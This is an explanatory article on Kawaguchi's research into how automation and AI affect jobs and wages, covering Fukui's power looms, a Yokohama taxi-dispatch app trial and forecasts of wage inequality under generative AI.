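A firm that automates may grow by taking business from competitors, who then cut jobs or close. A study of automating firms alone would miss those losses. To address this problem, Kawaguchi, Okazaki and Zhu (2024) used historical data to study how power looms changed weaving factories in Fukui, in *Factory Automation, Labor Demand, and Local Labor Market*. Fukui, a prefecture on the Sea of Japan, produced more than half of the country's plain export silk. They revised the paper in 2025 as *Factory Automation, Labor Demand,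 and Market Dynamics*.

Between 1905 and 1914, the number of power looms in Fukui grew from almost none to more than 7,000. A woman could work only one handloom but could tend two or more power looms, and output per worker rose two- to threefold. Kawaguchi, Tetsuji Okazaki and Xuanli Zhu used yearly records of 1,317 factories to compare those that adopted power looms with others in the same town or village that had not.

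Factories that adopted the machines did not employ fewer women. They employed about 50% more men, who installed and repaired the machines, but this meant only one or two extra men in a typical factory. Daily wages rose by about 10% for both men and women. Since output per worker had at least doubled, employers kept most of the gain. Kawaguchi, Okazaki and Zhu think employers could do this because women had few other places to work.

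Across the industry, however, female employment fell by 20% to 30%. Factories with low wages and low productivity closed because they could not match the power-loom factories' products or pay. An area that went from no power looms to full adoption lost an average of about one factory out of about five. When the researchers used the opening of new electricity stations as an instrument, the estimated loss rose to between two and three. In the 2024 version, they estimated that power looms reduced the number of women employed in an area by 28%.

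*Robots on Sale* follows firms that buy robots, so it could miss jobs lost at their competitors. *Robots and Employment* is less likely to miss these losses because its figures cover whole industries, including firms that shrink or close.

### Other technologies in Japan

Kawaguchi argues that new technology adds jobs if higher productivity leads to enough extra production. The effect on employment may therefore vary by technology, and evidence from outside manufacturing is mixed.

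Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2024), in *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, found that Japanese nursing homes with robots employed more people and kept them longer. The relationship was strongest for non-regular care workers and for robots that monitor residents. As robots took over certain tasks, staff spent more time on others. The study, which appeared in *Labour Economics* in 2025, does not establish that the robots caused the hiring, since expanding homes may be more likely to buy robots.

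Results for computers and software are less encouraging. Fukao, Ikeuchi and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of AI and Robots on Employment and Wages*, estimated how easily machines could take over each occupation in Japan and combined this with industry data for 2009–2019. They measured investment in information and communications technology, not purchases of robots, despite the title. Greater investment tended to reduce working hours and hold down wages, but the effect was much weaker in industries whose jobs were harder to automate. Highly educated, younger and male workers were less affected.

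## AI, taxi drivers and the forecast for wage inequality

The robots and power looms in Kawaguchi's earlier studies took over physical work. He then studied software that only gives advice, an app that tells taxi drivers where to look for passengers. In *AI, Skill, and Productivity* (2022), Kanazawa, Kawaguchi, Hitoshi Shigeoka and Yasutora Watanabe asked how much the app helped drivers in Yokohama, and whether it helped weaker drivers more than strong ones. They published the final version in *Management Science*, online in June 2025 and in print in 2026.

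The taxi study is part of a wider University of Tokyo project. In *Impacts of Artificial Intelligence on Labor*, Kawaguchi describes the project as a study of how AI affects employment, productivity, wages, hours and job satisfaction, with close attention to inequality.

### An app that finds passengers

The app, AI Navi, predicts where people will want taxis using machine learning, which finds patterns in past data. When a driver without a passenger switches it on, the screen shows a suggested route from the taxi's position and marks places where customers are likely. The driver decides whether to follow the route.

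The company behind the app, Mobility Technologies, let about 500 of Yokohama's 8,842 company taxi drivers use it free from 3 to 31 December 2019. Drivers got no reward for using it and no penalty for ignoring it. They switched it on in only 5% of the 62,309 searches for passengers in the data, and 61% of the drivers never tried it.

Kanazawa and colleagues measured productivity by cruising time, the minutes between dropping off one passenger and picking up the next on the street. Cruising took up about 58% of drivers' working time, excluding breaks. Since nearly all taxis in the city charge the same fares, a driver who finds passengers sooner earns more per hour. Daily takings would be a worse measure because some drivers may go home once they have earned enough for the day, so an app that helped them might shorten their working day without changing their takings.

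The economists measured skill by how quickly each driver usually found passengers, allowing for the area and the hour. They used records from October and November 2019, before the trial. This measures skill more directly than education or years of experience, but it also reflects abilities other than forecasting demand. Good drivers also stop at the front of the line at red lights, where people can see them, and avoid following another empty taxi. So it was not obvious in advance that the app would help weaker drivers most.

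### Separating the app's effect from slow hours

Drivers took an average of 15.6 minutes to find a passenger with the app and 11.7 minutes without it. They tended to switch it on when passengers were scarce, so the app probably did not slow them down.

Kanazawa and colleagues therefore compared the same driver with the app on and off, and adjusted for differences between the city's 18 wards and between all 696 hours of the trial:

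log(cruising time) = effect of the app + driver + ward + date and hour + chance

The driver term controls for lasting differences between drivers, and the date-and-hour term controls for anything that affects the whole city at once, such as rain. The model also allows for drivers who switch the app on partway through a search.

Before these adjustments, drivers were clearly more likely to use the app where and when passengers are usually hard to find. After the adjustments, this pattern disappeared. The remaining choices may have been close to random, since the drivers were trying out an app they had never seen before.

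The adjustments could still miss a local event, such as a concert that empties one neighborhood's streets for an hour. As a further check, the economists used the last passenger's drop-off location as an instrumental variable, because the passenger chooses it and drivers switch the app on sooner in areas they don't know well. They scored a ward's unfamiliarity as the share of a driver's past searches that started in other wards, so a ward where 70% had started would score 0.3.

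An unfamiliar area could also slow a driver down directly, which would invalidate the instrument. Kanazawa and colleagues therefore adjusted for how long each driver had previously taken to find passengers in each ward. They also added a second instrument, the number of times the driver had already used the app, which is less convincing because drivers chose how often to use it. The results hardly changed.

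### Who gained

The app reduced cruising time by 5.1% on average. The reduction was 7.4% for the least skilled third of drivers, 6.1% for the middle third and almost zero for the most skilled third. The estimate for the most skilled third is imprecise, so the app may have modestly shortened or lengthened their cruising time.

For a low-skilled driver, this saved about one minute per search. Because drivers spend only part of their working time cruising, 7% less cruising would allow roughly 4% more rides in the same hours.

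The app narrowed the productivity gap between the top and bottom thirds by about 14%. The gap in log cruising time was 0.51, so the bottom third took roughly two-thirds longer to find a passenger in similar conditions. The app reduced this gap by 0.072 (0.074 minus 0.002).

The more skilled half of drivers followed about 64% of the suggested routes and the less skilled half about 62%, so ignoring the advice does not explain why skilled drivers gained nothing. The app also did not send drivers to passengers who wanted only short trips, since the average fare per ride did not clearly change.

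The 14% figure applies only while drivers use the app. Low-skilled drivers switched it on in 5.2% of searches and high-skilled drivers in 4.8%, so the trial can hardly have changed the overall gap between them. Kanazawa and colleagues suggest that drivers may have used the app so little because they did not notice a saving of one minute or were reluctant to try new technology.

Wider use could also shrink the benefit. If every driver had the app, they might compete for the same passengers and gain only at each other's expense. Shorter waits might attract more passengers, but a trial with about 6% of the city's drivers cannot show which effect is larger.

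The economists had no wage data. But Yokohama's taxi companies usually pay drivers 45% to 60% of the fares they collect, so finding passengers faster should raise a driver's pay almost automatically. A weaker worker in a salaried job, by contrast, could become more productive without getting a raise.

The trial covered one occupation, one task and one month, and the app is older than today's generative AI. Kanazawa and colleagues think the result may extend to other work that depends on spotting patterns, such as a paralegal's search for unusual clauses in contracts or a pathologist's search for cancer cells. They also note that self-driving cars could replace taxi drivers altogether, which would make differences in the drivers' skill irrelevant.

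In the University of Tokyo's *AI narrows the productivity gap* (2025), Watanabe called the app a "deskilling" technology because it makes an existing skill less valuable. Kawaguchi suggested that companies retrain employees in abilities that complement AI. He expected employers to increasingly look for qualities that AI cannot yet replicate, such as communication skills.

### A changed view of inequality

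In a 2022 post on the University of Tokyo website, Kawaguchi and Watanabe suggested that AI could reduce wage inequality across the whole labor market. Computers and robots had replaced tasks in low-paid occupations and widened pay gaps. Research had found that well-paid, highly skilled occupations were more exposed to AI, so Kawaguchi and Watanabe expected AI to narrow the gaps between occupations. The taxi study suggested that AI would narrow gaps within occupations too.

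By October 2025, Kawaguchi had changed his mind about gaps between occupations. In his *Nikkei* article, which RIETI translated as *AI and Employment*, he reviewed three kinds of research on generative AI and made a forecast.

Some researchers measure exposure to AI, meaning how much of an occupation's work AI could do or assist with, whether or not it does so yet. They list the tasks in each occupation and ask experts, or an AI model, which ones AI could do. In *AI and Employment*, Kawaguchi cites a famous early example by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, who concluded in 2013 that AI and other machines would replace 47% of American jobs within 10 to 20 years. No mass job losses followed, which Kawaguchi takes as a warning that a job does not disappear just because a machine could do it. He also cites the International Labour Organization, which found in a May 2025 report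 that a quarter of the world's workers are exposed to generative AI, office workers most of all.

Other researchers study one occupation and compare workers who use AI with workers who do not, preferably after assigning them at random. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that generative AI helped people write faster and better, with larger gains for weaker writers. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford University and colleagues found that it helped customer-service staff in the Philippines solve problems faster, and that beginners gained most. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a paper on developing economies, reports their average productivity gain as 15%. Kawaguchi considers these results natural, since AI learns from examples and then gives every worker the same help, and he notes that the taxi study found the same pattern earlier. Trials of more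 complex work give less consistent results, and sometimes the stronger workers gain more.

Kawaguchi's third group of studies uses data from the whole economy. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard compared workers who used generative AI with those who did not, and found no effect on income or hours in 2023 and 2024. In the United States, Andrew Johnston and Christos Makridis found that employment and wages had grown in states and industries with many exposed jobs. Both rose where AI still required human help and fell where it could do the work alone. Kawaguchi concluded that the evidence on wages was unsettled but found it plausible that workers gain where AI complements them.

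### The forecast, with numbers

Kawaguchi expects generative AI to narrow pay gaps between people in the same occupation, because it helps weaker workers most. He expects it to widen gaps between occupations, because highly specialized occupations tend to be more exposed to AI, which will make people in them more productive. He thinks the widening will probably be larger than the narrowing.

To see how the two effects combine, it helps to measure inequality by the variance of wages, which is larger when wages are more spread out. It has two parts:

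total variance = average variance within occupations + variance of average wages between occupations

These invented numbers show an economy in which the forecast comes true:

| Part of wage variance (invented numbers) | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Within occupations | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Between occupations | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Total | 0.25 | 0.27 |

Inequality rises even though AI makes pay more equal within every occupation. If the variance between occupations rose only to 0.16, total variance would fall to 0.24.

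Kawaguchi expects the first outcome because differences between occupations already explain a large part of wage inequality. This is a good reason if AI changes inequality within and between occupations by similar percentages. In the example, a 20% fall within occupations would subtract 0.02, while a 20% rise between them would add 0.03. But AI could change one part much more than the other, and Kawaguchi does not estimate either change. Differences between occupations may also matter less in Japan, where many firms have traditionally tied pay to length of service.

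The forecast also depends on whether researchers assume that AI will replace tasks in exposed occupations or complement the workers in them, so the same exposure figures can support different forecasts. In 2022 Kawaguchi and Watanabe assumed that AI would replace tasks in well-paid occupations and hold down pay there, but in 2025 Kawaguchi assumed that it would mostly complement the people in those occupations.

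### Evidence since the forecast

Most newer studies measure jobs rather than wage inequality, so they test the forecast only indirectly. In *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) used 1.25 billion job advertisements and 154 million employment records from 41 countries. They identified companies that had adopted generative AI by looking for advertisements for jobs that involve using it. They compared the foreign affiliates of these companies with similar affiliates of other companies.

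Junior employees' share of the workforce fell at the affiliates of AI adopters, mainly because senior employment grew. Business Standard's *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles* (2026) reports that senior employment rose 6.7% and junior employment fell 3% over five years. Senior employment also shifted toward occupations more exposed to AI. This fits Kawaguchi's view that AI complements experienced people in specialized work.

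The results for beginners are harder to reconcile with the forecast. They gained most from AI in the trials Kawaguchi cites, yet employers now seem to want relatively fewer of them, possibly because AI can do much of the routine work firms used to give them. A beginner who uses AI may be more productive than before but still less useful to the firm than an experienced colleague who also uses it.

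Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found a larger effect in American payroll records. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to less exposed ones, while employment of experienced workers stayed stable. The losses were greatest where AI automates work rather than assisting people. But *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites other research that found no systematic difference in employment between more and less exposed occupations, and warns that wider economic shocks may explain some of the decline.

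Newer Danish evidence complicates the finding of no effect that Kawaguchi cited. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) followed firms that first used AI in 2023 and compared each firm's employment with its earlier trend. By late 2025, employment at these firms had fallen 11% further below trend than at firms without AI. The whole difference came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent employees, which hired fewer people rather than laying off more. Humlum and Vestergaard compared people by whether they used AI at work, a method that could easily miss people whom firms never hired. The firms in the newer study were too small to affect total Danish employment noticeably.

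Bonin and colleagues found no change in wages, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that employers had mainly adjusted employment rather than pay. This matters for Kawaguchi's forecast because wage variance includes only people who have jobs. If AI keeps young people out of an occupation, pay within it could look more equal, since beginners usually earn the least.

Uneven use of AI could also weaken the narrowing of pay gaps within occupations. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed American workers for *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* and found that in most occupations, fewer than half used generative AI. If the strongest workers adopt it first, pay gaps within an occupation could widen, even though weaker workers would gain more from using it.

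### Early signs in Japan

Japanese data are more limited, partly because companies there were slow to adopt generative AI. The Japan Institute for Labour Policy and Training (2026), in *日本における生成AIの導入後の従業員への影響*, reports that only 10.6% of workers were at firms using generative AI in mid-2024. Uses included drafting and editing text, analyzing data, translating and writing code.

In a Kyodo News survey of 111 large companies in spring 2026, 23% planned to hire fewer new graduates for the 2027 fiscal year, according to News On Japan's *AI Reshapes Japan’s Job Market* (2026). The figure alone does not show how much of the planned cuts is due to AI. In a sponsored Nikkei Business article, *産業雇用安定センター40周年、その先へ* (2026), Junichi Okazaki, who heads a Japanese foundation that helps workers move between companies, said that AI had not caused large-scale layoffs in Japan. In the same article, the consultant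 Yoku Date warned that young employees could lose the simple tasks that Japanese firms have usually used to train them. If that happens, AI could slow the growth of human capital even while it helps beginners with their current work.

Estimates of AI's effect on productivity vary widely. RIETI's *How Much Does AI Raise Productivity?* (2026) estimates a likely gain of about 0.2 percentage points over the next several years, compared with current productivity growth of less than 0.5%. The Daiwa Institute of Research's *AI活用で日本経済はどう変わるのか？* (2026) projects that generative AI will raise annual productivity growth by 0.5 percentage points over ten years but replace some workers, mainly in clerical jobs.

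A longer-term projection raises a problem for Kawaguchi's view of wage gaps between occupations. In *AIは誰の仕事を奪うのか*, a Dai-ichi Life Research Institute report, Hoshino (2026) estimates the effects in Japan by 2050 if AI software spread widely but AI-controlled machines did not. Some occupations, including office work and information technology, would have a surplus of 8.2 million workers, while others, including care and construction, would be short of 5.5 million. If wages responded to these shortages, care workers' pay would rise relative to that of many better-paid office workers, and wage gaps between occupations could narrow, as Kawaguchi and Watanabe expected in 2022.
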